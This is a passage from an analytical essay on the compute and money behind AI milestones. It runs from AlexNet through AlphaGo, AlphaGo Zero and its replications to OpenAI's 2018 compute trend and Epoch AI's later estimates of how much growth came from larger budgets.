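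I think the objection is right that without Li's decision to spend the money, the jump in 2012 would have been smaller or wouldn't have happened. But every team in the contest had been able to use the same labelled pictures since 2010, so the labels can't explain why the Toronto team did so much better than the rest. ImageNet was free for that team, as the cheap-resource explanation requires.

Labelling had also just become cheaper. Before Mechanical Turk opened in 2005, a university group would have had to hire and supervise students to do the same work. Other teams avoided the expense. Le and colleagues used unlabelled YouTube frames, partly because labels were scarce, and the Swiss group made extra digits by distorting the ones it had. Neither method improved photo recognition as much as 1.2 million labels did.

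### Better methods after 2012

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much computation later methods needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. For most of the networks, Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions and multiplied the operations per image by the number of images processed before the network reached that accuracy. Their copy of AlexNet had the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and used half as many operations per pass.

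Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made computation 11 times cheaper. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 61% of the combined gain and hardware for 39%. If computation per dollar instead followed Epoch AI's measured trend for graphics chips, doubling every two and a half years, hardware improved only sevenfold and methods account for 66%. The chess programs of 2013 to 2021 gave nearly the same split. Together, the two gains would reduce the value of the hardware AlexNet used up from $9 to two or three cents.

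The 44-fold gain is less certain than it appears. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if the Toronto team had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the training schedule for every network except AlexNet, and this often improved the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Some of the better methods took a lot of computing to find. EfficientNet came partly out of architecture search, in which a computer trains many candidate designs and keeps the best. By OpenAI's count, one earlier search of this kind used about 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, so a saving credited to better methods may have depended on a large budget.

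The bigger problem for AlexNet itself is that the measurement starts in 2012. It shows how much less computation was needed to match AlexNet's result in later years, but not how much the older methods would have needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown believe AlexNet was a large advance over those methods in efficiency but didn't estimate its size. They suggest that new capabilities in general might represent a hundredfold gain in efficiency or more. If that holds for AlexNet, the method deserves more of the credit than the cards do, and the rival teams could have bought the same two cards without closing much of the gap.

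AlexNet is one of the clearest cases against the budget explanation. Any team in the contest could have afforded the hardware, and a few gaming cards could match whatever advantage Google got from its thousand machines. The cheap-resource explanation does much better, but it explains why the jump was possible by about 2011 better than why it came from Toronto in 2012. Sales to gamers had funded the chips' development, and Li's group had paid for the labels. By the two-question test, a well-funded team could have done it a year or so earlier and a poor team could have done it at the same time, so the remaining credit goes to the people who combined these resources.

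## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, 2015 to 2017

AlexNet's two graphics cards cost less than a month's pay, whereas AlphaGo, which DeepMind unveiled in January 2016, took the resources of a large company. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-size board without a handicap (free stones for the weaker player at the start). In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

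A Go position offers about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every line of play. AlphaGo narrowed the search with convolutional networks like AlexNet. A policy network picked out promising moves after training to predict the choices of strong players in nearly 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. A second copy of it improved by playing against its own earlier versions, and its games were used to train a value network to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo used both kinds of network in Monte Carlo tree search, which other strong Go programs already used. It explored promising sequences of moves and evaluated the position each one led to by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast game played out to the end. It then chose the move it had explored most.

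DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 50 GPUs. Training the policy network on KGS positions took three weeks, improving it through self-play took a day, and training the value network took a week, for a total of 34,800 GPU-hours. The value network also needed 30 million new games, and playing them at the policy network's 3 milliseconds per move would add roughly 5,000 GPU-hours. The combined total of about 40,000 GPU-hours is about 150 times the 264 used to train AlexNet. It would cost about $40,000 at an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, not counting failed experiments or salaries.

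AlphaGo also needed a lot of hardware to play. One version ran on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and the largest that DeepMind tested had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs, ran on 32 CPUs. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* reported that AlphaGo used 176 GPUs in the Lee match too, but DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had switched by then to 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

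### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

Brundage argued in early 2016, before the Lee Sedol match, that AlphaGo's strength showed little about AI progress unless one adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

On DeepMind's Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning 79% of games, more hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. Comparing the largest AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore meant comparing the best play on a huge computer with the best play on a small one. Brundage also suggested that, with the same algorithms, a project 10 or 20 years later might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap, while one 10 or 20 years earlier probably couldn't have reached superhuman play at all.

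Rival programs were also improving quickly, for the same reason. Facebook's darkforest, built by one or two people, had added a neural network and tree search and reached 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months before. An experimental version of Zen, one of the two leading commercial programs, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly also because of neural networks. A match between darkforest and AlphaGo on equal hardware would have been the fairest test, but darkforest was offline.

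DeepMind had collected the KGS games itself, and nobody knew how well AlphaGo would play without them. Its team had 15 to 20 people, far more than any earlier Go project Brundage knew of, and some of them were experts in computer Go. A team like that should beat the trend set by one or two programmers. Brundage still called the result impressive and put it perhaps a few years ahead of that trend. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected such a result to take another decade, but in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the ratings of Go programs and predicted superhuman play within four years.

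DeepMind's own tests allow a closer look at the hardware part of this argument. They varied the hardware while leaving the program alone:

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 Elo points, more than half of the total gain from 1 GPU to 280. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added 278 points, so the expensive part of the hardware produced the smaller part of the gain. The climb from amateur to professional level that Brundage described happened mostly on a single machine.

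Crazy Stone's rating was 1,929. AlphaGo was about 250 points stronger with a single GPU and 961 points stronger with eight. The single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone started with four free stones. The cluster accounts for about a fifth of the 1,211 points between Crazy Stone and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. If the experimental Zen was a rank stronger than the version DeepMind tested, that narrows the gap by perhaps another 230 points. Most of the gap remains, and better methods and the people who found them are the most likely explanation.

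AlphaGo's networks were also strong by themselves, though less so than some accounts suggest. Without search, the policy network trained through self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program. The best earlier network had won 11%. But in DeepMind's tournament, a policy network without search won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. Brundage wrote that AlphaGo beat every existing program even without tree search, but DeepMind's results support that only for AlphaGo without rollouts, which still used search.

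### Stronger play on less hardware

AlphaGo Zero answered Brundage's question about data. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. A single network proposed moves and estimated who would win. For each move in a practice game, the program ran 1,600 steps of tree search, which usually found better moves than the network had proposed. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made the next round of searches stronger.

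After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero outperformed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many layers for 40 days. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version and 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui. It played on 4 TPUs, while the Lee Sedol version used 48.

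The hardware used during play can't explain AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), Facebook's account of its own copy of the system, found that doubling the amount of search added about 200 Elo points. At that rate, using a twelfth of the chips would have lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating by about 700 points, yet it was still 1,446 points ahead. The figures for the first AlphaGo suggest a much smaller loss, since doubling its cluster added only about 50 points.

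Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credited the falling hardware needs first to better chips and later to better algorithms. The switch from 176 GPUs to 48 TPUs cut the chips' rated power from over 40,000 watts to about 10,000. The drop from 48 TPUs to 4 came with the new method, before AlphaGo Zero. Andy Okun reported from AlphaGo's May 2017 match against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, that, according to David Silver, the program needed a tenth of the computation of the version that played Lee Sedol.

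Silver and colleagues also measured the effect of the new network design by training four networks on the same set of games. Replacing the old layers with residual ones, a design from image recognition that lets each block of layers make small corrections to its input, added over 600 rating points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. These gains cost DeepMind little, because others had already published the residual design. Without any search, the 40-day network was rated 3,055, close to the full program that beat Fan Hui with 176 GPUs.

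DeepMind also trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's on human games. This network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Human games were therefore unnecessary for a developer that could pay for the computing power to replace them. AlphaGo had started from 160,000 free human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games of its own in the three-day run.

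### Counting in handicap stones

In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regarded AlphaGo as evidence that AI progress comes in sharp jumps, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to show that both programs fit the earlier trend in Go. Christiano measured strength in handicap stones, treating one stone as one amateur rank or 230 Elo points. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and the best had reached 4 to 5 amateur dan by 2012. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui almost four years later was 4 to 5 stones stronger, with one of those stones due to more computing power during play, so by this count it roughly matched the trend.

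AlphaGo Zero was another 8 stones stronger. Christiano first estimated that this was five or six years ahead of schedule after allowing for hardware, then recalculated using Elo ratings. The program was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate of 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years early. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the hardware used in play, and some more because the ratings came from games between related programs, which tend to exaggerate gaps at the top. The final guess was about ten years.

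Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the graph's unit in hindsight because they made the curve look smooth, and said that going from amateur 5 dan to the top professional level in four years was a huge leap. Christiano replied that the graph came from before AlphaGo. AI Impacts, whose history of Go programs starts with one from 1968, cites a warning from David Fotland, who wrote a leading program, that ratings from before programs played on the KGS Go server are poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments.

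Christiano's figure of ten years would put AlphaGo Zero at the threshold for a substantial discontinuity. The order of events matters more to the question of money. The 2015 program, which drew attention for its large cluster, was near the trend. The jump above the trend came over the next two years, while the hardware used for play shrank and the hardware used for training grew enormously.

### What AlphaGo Zero cost

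Press reports obscured that growth. Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017) reported that the program had trained on one machine with 4 TPUs, and concluded that brute computing power wasn't responsible for its success. The program used those four TPUs to play matches, not to train. At 0.4 seconds per move, one machine can make 648,000 moves in three days, enough for about 3,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its three days of training.

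*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) estimates the cost of the computing. At 211 moves per game, the practice games would have taken one four-TPU machine 13 years, so finishing in three days took about 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs. Google was by then renting TPUs to the public for $6.50 an hour, and at that price the three-day run would have cost $3 million. The 40-day run had 29 million games and a network twice as deep, and would have cost $35.4 million if each move took twice as long.

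This estimate assumes that each practice machine had four TPUs, like the match machine. If each had only one, the cost would be a quarter as much. The rental price is also for a newer chip, because Google didn't rent out its first-generation TPUs, which probably played the games.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the hardware used for training had cost as much as $35 million and that other DeepMind projects used it too. That is a purchase cost, and it matches the rental estimate only by coincidence. In *Self taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, a 2017 news story, Hassabis put the hardware at $25 million. The story gives this as the price of the four TPUs, which can't be right, because each chip would have cost over $6 million. Divided among some 6,000 chips, $25 million to $35 million comes to about $4,000 to $6,000 each.

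The long run's 40 days are 5.5% of two years of use, which puts its amortised cost at $1.4 million to $1.9 million. Electricity would have added little. At 40 watts a chip and ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the TPUs would have used about $22,000 worth, and the machines around them perhaps several times as much.

Carey's estimate of $3 million for the final run is somewhat higher. It assumes that Google's internal cost was a tenth of the public price. Carey widened the estimate to between $3 million and $10 million to cover the whole experiment. A second estimate, which started from the $35 million of hardware and allowed for its other uses, gave $10 million to $30 million. The two ranges meet at $10 million, which Carey took as a rough total for the final run and the experiments before it.

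| What the figure measures | Cost |
|---|---|
| Renting TPUs for the 3-day run | $3.0 million |
| Renting TPUs for the 40-day run | $35.4 million |
| Buying the hardware | $25 million or $35 million |
| The 40-day run's share of the hardware, over two years | $1.4 million to $1.9 million |
| Google's internal cost for the 40-day run (Carey) | about $3 million |
| The whole project's computing (Carey) | about $10 million |

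At rental prices, AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run cost nearly 900 times as much as the $40,000 estimated for the first AlphaGo's training. A lower limit on the increase is 75-fold, which assumes that Google paid the full rental price for the first AlphaGo and only $3 million for AlphaGo Zero. On Epoch AI's trend, computing power per dollar would have grown about 1.7-fold in those two years, so the ordinary fall in prices explains little of the growth in computing power. DeepMind spent much more on AlphaGo Zero, and it used chips that cost Google much less than the public price.

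### Chips that were cheap for one company

Google designed the TPU to run neural networks in its own data centres, for services with very many users. It paid to design and make the chips, but not the profit margin that NVIDIA added to the price of a GPU. Once the chip was designed, each extra one cost only what it took to make. DeepMind benefited because Google owned it.

AlexNet was trained on graphics cards that anyone could buy, but in 2016 TPUs were available only inside Google. A newly cheap resource that only one company can use works much like a large budget. Its lower cost doesn't help rivals copy the result, and outsiders tracking chip prices wouldn't see the jump coming.

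DeepMind also shared the hardware with other projects, so reallocation played a part. According to the American Go Association, Hassabis told a conference in Toronto that the company had stopped the AlphaGo Zero experiment before finding its limit. "We needed the computers for something else," he said, so each week of Go displaced other research.

### The copies

DeepMind didn't release AlphaGo Zero's code, so other teams had to rebuild the system from its description. Their results show how much of DeepMind's spending was necessary.

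DeepMind itself needed far less compute for the next version, AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with one method. For Go, it used 5,000 first-generation TPUs and about 41 TPU-years, which would have cost $2.3 million at $6.50 per TPU-hour. It then beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

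Leela Zero, an open-source project that began in late 2017, had no budget for computing, so volunteers ran its practice games on their own computers. Facebook started later and trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 NVIDIA V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. The version it released in May 2018 won all 20 of its games against top professionals. It also won 980 of 998 games against a Leela Zero network from the previous month, which was itself strong and had taken longer to train.

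V100s rented for about $3 an hour at the time, so ELF OpenGo's training would have cost an outsider $1.9 million, close to the price of AlphaZero and of AlphaGo Zero's short run. Facebook needed only the published method and a similar budget, not TPUs. But the V100 had been on sale only since 2017. In 2016 the same work would have taken more of the older GPUs, and no lab outside DeepMind had the method.

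KataGo, which David J. Wu built in 2019, used the same kind of GPU as ELF OpenGo, but fewer than 30 of them. After 19 days and about 1.4 GPU-years, it was stronger than ELF OpenGo's final network. Wu achieved this 50-fold reduction in computation without cheaper chips, by changing how the program used its practice games and what the network learned from them. Some of the gain came from knowledge specific to Go, so the reduction would be smaller for a fully general method like AlphaZero's.

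KataGo's final training run would have cost about $37,000 at $3 an hour, slightly less than the $40,000 estimated for the first AlphaGo's. The first AlphaGo used a cluster to beat the European champion. About four years later, KataGo was stronger than a program that had beaten top professionals 20–0 on a single GPU. GPUs changed little between 2017 and 2019, so a careful team might have matched Wu's result two years earlier. But Wu could read what DeepMind and Facebook had learned from their expensive runs, and it isn't clear that anyone would have found the cheaper method without them.

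## The 2018 estimate of compute growth and its critics

The best-known graph of how much computing AI uses comes from *AI and Compute*, a post that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published for OpenAI in May 2018. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The highest point on the graph is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had described seven months earlier and which used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Moore's law would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

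Amodei and Hernandez chose fifteen systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail for an estimate. As with AlexNet, they estimated the compute by counting operations or by working from the hardware. Where they could do both, the two estimates were close. They got 0.098 and 0.12 petaflop/s-days for VGG, an image network from Oxford, and 22 and 31 for Google's architecture search, which trained 12,800 small networks. They confirmed most of the figures with the researchers who had done the work.

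The least certain estimate is for Google's 2016 translation system, the largest run on the graph outside Go. Google had described an experiment that used 96 GPUs for nine days, or about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. It trained its production model on 100 to 1,000 times more text but went through the text once instead of ten times, so that model must have needed 10 to 100 times the compute. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the experiment's compute by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days. The trend doesn't depend on this guess or on Go, since compute grew about 4,000-fold in the four years from AlexNet to the architecture search of November 2016, doubling every four months.

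"AI and Compute" gave some of the credit to chips that did more operations per dollar, and most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Its inputs support this. AlexNet used 2 GPUs for five and a half days, while the architecture search used 800 GPUs, each 2.7 times as fast as AlexNet's, for 28 days. On a log scale, 70% of the growth in compute between the two came from the number of chips, 19% from longer training and 11% from faster chips. But as with the pre-2012 data, these numbers can't distinguish the ability to use more chips from the willingness to buy them.

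### How much of the growth was money?

OpenAI didn't estimate how much of the 300,000-fold growth in compute came from higher spending and how much from lower prices. A rough division is possible by applying the logarithmic split to the costs already worked out for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

| Cost basis | AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero | Growth in spending | Budget's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware purchase | $1,180 | $35 million | 30,000-fold | 82% |
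| Hardware purchase, lower estimate | $1,180 | $1 million to $9 million | 850- to 7,600-fold | 53–71% |
| Hardware used up, over two years | $9 | $1.9 million | 210,000-fold | 97% |
| Hardware used up at a market rate of depreciation, plus electricity | $12 | $600,000 | 50,000-fold | 86% |
| Google's internal cost, against AlexNet's hardware and electricity | $15 | $3 million | 200,000-fold | 97% |

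Spending accounts for about four fifths of the growth in compute when measured by purchase cost, and for nearly all of it by most versions of amortised cost. The two measures differ mainly because of training time. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and AlexNet for five and a half, but a chip's purchase price is the same however long the run lasts. A lab can't use its hardware for anything else during a run, so amortised cost is the better measure of what the result cost, though purchase cost is a better guide to who could have attempted it.

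The lower purchase estimate comes from Amodei and Hernandez, who believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars. Hassabis had put the value of AlphaGo Zero's hardware at up to $35 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a first-generation TPU was worth about $5,500, a middle value between its manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. At that price, the 6,380 TPUs of the rental estimate come to $35 million, or about $9 million if each practice machine had only one TPU, so the disagreement may be only about the number of chips in a machine.

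Price trends lead to a similar answer without any cost estimates. If computing became seven times cheaper over the period, lower prices account for 15% of the growth. If it became only about four times cheaper, as Epoch AI's trend for graphics chips implies, they account for 11%.

A bigger problem is the compute figure itself. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, while OpenAI's figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days is 1.6 × 10²³, about 250 times as many. Epoch AI had earlier put the program above 10²³ too. It doesn't explain the change in its table, but the new figure almost certainly leaves out the compute used to play the games that the network learned from. In the 40-day run, DeepMind adjusted the network 3.1 million times, using 2,048 positions each time. At roughly 10¹¹ operations per position, this training alone comes to 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

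The total compute used to build AlphaGo Zero should include its self-play games, because the program had no other data. But AlexNet's total leaves out the work of collecting and labelling ImageNet, which people did. If we count only the compute used for learning, it grew about 1,400-fold between the two systems. On a logarithmic scale, generating data by computer accounts for over 40% of the estimated 300,000-fold growth.

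The split also describes only record runs. Labs face roughly similar chip prices at any one date, so the largest run of each year mostly comes from the biggest spender. Amodei and Hernandez listed some important results that had used modest amounts of compute, including the Transformer, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017, or 16 times as much as AlexNet. Chips had become nearly four times cheaper by then, so the Transformer cost Google only about four times as much as AlexNet had cost, and higher spending accounts for about half of the growth. Four months later, AlphaGo Zero used 21,000 times as much compute as the Transformer.

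### Carey's ceiling

Carey asked how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. Compute in the largest run grew tenfold about every year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so Carey estimated that the cost of the largest run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million in total. Carey set the US government's limit at 1% of GDP, about $200 billion, because the Manhattan Project had taken roughly that share. At the estimated rate, the cost would rise from $10 million to $200 billion in five to six years.

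Companies would reach their limits sooner. Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development, and a single run would cost that much in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised hardware could delay the limits by another three or four years if it made computation 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the normal decline in prices. Overall, Carey estimated that growth would reach its limits in 3.5 to 10 years.

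The calculation mistakenly uses the number of years a tenfold increase takes (0.97) instead of the number of tenfold increases in a year (1.03). Correcting this shortens the estimates by less than a tenth. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a congressional hearing that the trend should last another five years on existing hardware. By Carey's numbers, no company could have kept up with it for that long.

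If the trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero until OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest training run would have used about 9 × 10²⁸ operations. Training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, roughly 4,000 times fewer, at an amortised cost of $40 million. At the same price per operation, a run on the trend line would have cost about $170 billion. This supports Carey's prediction that costs would approach the government's limit at about that time.

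In practice, the trend ended while labs were still spending far below the ceiling, and they stayed below it for years. The most expensive run in Epoch AI's cost table is Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, seven years after Carey wrote. It cost $500 million, a fortieth of the limit for companies. Grok 4 used 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, whereas on the old trend a company would have passed 13 million in early 2022. Carey had warned that the figures were upper bounds and that the trend might stop sooner, for instance if AI turned out to be less useful economically than people expected.

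### Did faster growth mean lower returns?

*AI and Compute* treated the growth as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel thought the opposite conclusion was more natural, because if people had underestimated how fast computing power was growing, they must have overestimated how much progress each increase produced. They must also have overestimated how long the growth could last, since Carey had shown that it would run into financial limits.

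For example, suppose a benchmark score rises by ten points a year. If compute doubles every two years, the score rises 20 points per doubling. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, there are about 3.5 doublings a year, and the score rises fewer than three points with each. If budgets then stop growing and compute goes back to doubling every two years, the score will rise by only 1.4 points a year if nothing else changes.

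Garfinkel pointed out that people usually draw this conclusion in other fields. Drug companies worry about "Eroom's Law" (Moore's spelled backwards), the observation that spending on research has grown exponentially while the number of new drugs hasn't. Anyone who wants to treat AI differently should have a reason. One possible reason is that much more capable systems become easy to build once compute passes some threshold, such as the amount of computing the human brain does. Faster growth in compute would then reach that threshold sooner. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all the steps of such an argument convincing.

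One weakness of the pessimistic reading is that it assumes the progress and the compute came from the same systems. The 3.4-month doubling describes the largest runs, while much of the progress people had noticed by 2018 came from cheap ones such as the Transformer. Dividing the whole field's progress by the compute growth of its largest projects therefore understates the returns. Also, discovering that compute grew faster than we thought doesn't change how much progress there had been. It attributes more of that progress to compute and less to better methods, which makes the outlook worse only if compute growth has to slow down and nothing replaces it.

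Garfinkel was right that the growth couldn't last, but the predicted slowdown in progress hasn't come. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared. The rate for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, compared with tenfold a year in the old trend. Some of the extra progress probably comes from new training methods and from inference compute, which isn't counted in training compute. This also counts against Garfinkel's forecast, which assumed that nothing else would replace bigger training runs as a source of progress.

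### The stall after 2018

The trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI announced it. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added the largest recent experiments to OpenAI's graph. The record for training compute had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but it doubled less than once in the next three years. Staying on the trend would have taken a run with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. That estimate may be too low, since doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero would have required about 2,700 times GPT-3's compute by April 2021.

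Readers questioned the compute estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. A higher figure could have restored the trend. Lyzhov estimated 2 × 10²³ operations, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. An earlier calculation had given 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have put AlphaStar roughly on the trend line, but it assumed that DeepMind trained 600 agents for 14 days each. Lyzhov replied that DeepMind had trained the agents one after another, so the 14 days covered all of them, and that the later paper described 12 agents training for 44 days. Another reader then found that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with boards that hold several chips, and cut the estimate to 6 × 10²². Epoch AI now lists 1.1 × 10²³. The errors were large, but all the later figures are too low to restore the trend.

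Whether growth stalled depends on how one counts AlphaGo Zero. Without its practice games, the largest run of 2016 and 2017 was Google's translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, and the record had grown 47-fold by the time OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. On this count, compute doubled every eight months, a sharp slowdown from the earlier 3.4 months but not a stall.

Sevilla and colleagues suggested several reasons why growth stopped in 2018. A chip shortage from 2020 to 2022 pushed GPU prices in Germany and Austria up to three times the list price. Engineers found it hard to split huge models across many machines. Companies may have reached the limits of their budgets, or kept their biggest runs secret. The shortage came too late to explain the stop, and budgets of a few million dollars were hardly a limit for Google. The engineering explanation is more plausible, at least for the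 early years.

Epoch AI suggested a related explanation in its 2024 study of training compute. It proposed that labs had a compute overhang between 2010 and 2018, because their experiments were small compared with the computing power they could get. Once researchers saw that bigger networks worked better, they could scale up training quickly on small clusters. Beyond about 10²² operations they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, so growth slowed. Epoch AI wasn't confident in this explanation. If it is right, the 3.4-month doubling was a one-time catch-up that nobody should have extrapolated.

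Language models fit the overhang story well because they were still catching up. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations in June 2018, and Google's T5-11B used 3.3 × 10²² in October 2019. That is an increase of about 1,800 times in 16 months, during the supposed stall. Yet the amortised cost of T5-11B's final run was only about $80,000. DeepMind had already spent well over a million dollars on a Go program, so language models could grow much larger before they cost more than that.

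### Two trends instead of one

Sevilla and colleagues had more data than OpenAI, with 123 systems in all. To check OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, they fitted a line to 31 systems from the same years and got 3.7 months, so OpenAI hadn't miscounted. When they extended the data to 2022, the doubling time came out at 5.7 months.

The preferred analysis in "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" uses two trend lines. Ordinary systems doubled their compute every five to six months both before and after 2016. A second group, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015, used 10 to 100 times more compute than ordinary systems and doubled about every 10 months. On this reading, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time came partly from a jump between the two lines, because its single line ran from the ordinary systems of 2012 to the flagships of 2017, after companies had started paying for a new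 kind of project.

Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale group by eye and then set a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice, which is a reason for caution. But the doubling time stays between 10 and 12 months when the threshold is moved to include anywhere from 20 to 32 systems. To support treating these systems as a separate category, they gave rough costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, which suggest that spending on flagships fell after 2017. On the amortised basis that Epoch AI uses, however, GPT-3 cost $2 million and AlphaGo Zero $600,000, so whether spending rose or fell depends on how cost is measured.

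The 2024 study from Epoch AI replaced the large-scale group with a simpler one, the ten largest models at any time. It left out AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master because including them made growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Compute in this group grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 puts the largest run of March 2023 at 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, which is within that range, while the old trend was off by a factor of 4,000.

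### The budget's share, recomputed

Epoch AI's 2023 cost study found that higher spending accounted for roughly 70 to 85% of compute growth across all notable systems. The share was lower for large-scale systems, whose costs had risen by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year since 2015. Adding the usual 0.12 for cheaper chips puts their compute growth at about 0.32 orders of magnitude a year, with spending accounting for around 60% of it. The large-scale series begins with the expensive Go programs, which makes later growth in spending look small.

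Epoch AI also repeated Carey's exercise in the study. If costs kept growing at the rate for all systems, the most expensive training run would cost 1% of US GDP in 2032. Epoch AI's best guess, which allows for slower growth in spending, was 2040, with a range from 2033 to 2062. On Carey's projection, spending would have reached a comparable threshold in 2023 or 2024.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that amortised cost grew 2.4-fold a year, based on 41 models that were among the ten largest of their time. Compute grew 4.2-fold a year, so higher spending accounts for 61% of the growth. If TPUs are left out, cost grew about threefold a year and the share is 77%. The TPU costs are estimates and less reliable than GPU prices, but it makes sense that including TPUs lowers the share, because Google's chips are cheaper and less of the growth in compute then comes from spending. Cottier and colleagues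 also used a price trend for 32-bit arithmetic, and noted that chips had gained more from the switch to less precise number formats.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has the newest figures. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The three rates are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to 5. Larger budgets account for ln 3.5 / ln 5, or 78%, of the growth in compute if their share is calculated from the growth in costs. They account for 75% if it is calculated as what remains after the growth in chip performance per dollar.

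These shares are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows four- to sixfold a year and performance per dollar grows 36% to 66% a year. At the extremes of these ranges, larger budgets account for 63% and 83% of the growth in compute. Company-wide spending on compute is growing at similar rates, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

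Money plays a smaller role when spending is measured by the purchase price of the machines, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year, so each run used up more of its cluster's value. The paper also cites staff pay as a reason training costs grew faster than hardware costs, but the 2.4-fold growth in training costs that it uses for the comparison covers only hardware and energy. Bigger purchases, longer runs and better chips multiply to about fourfold growth in compute a year, of which they account for 47%, 24% and 29% respectively.

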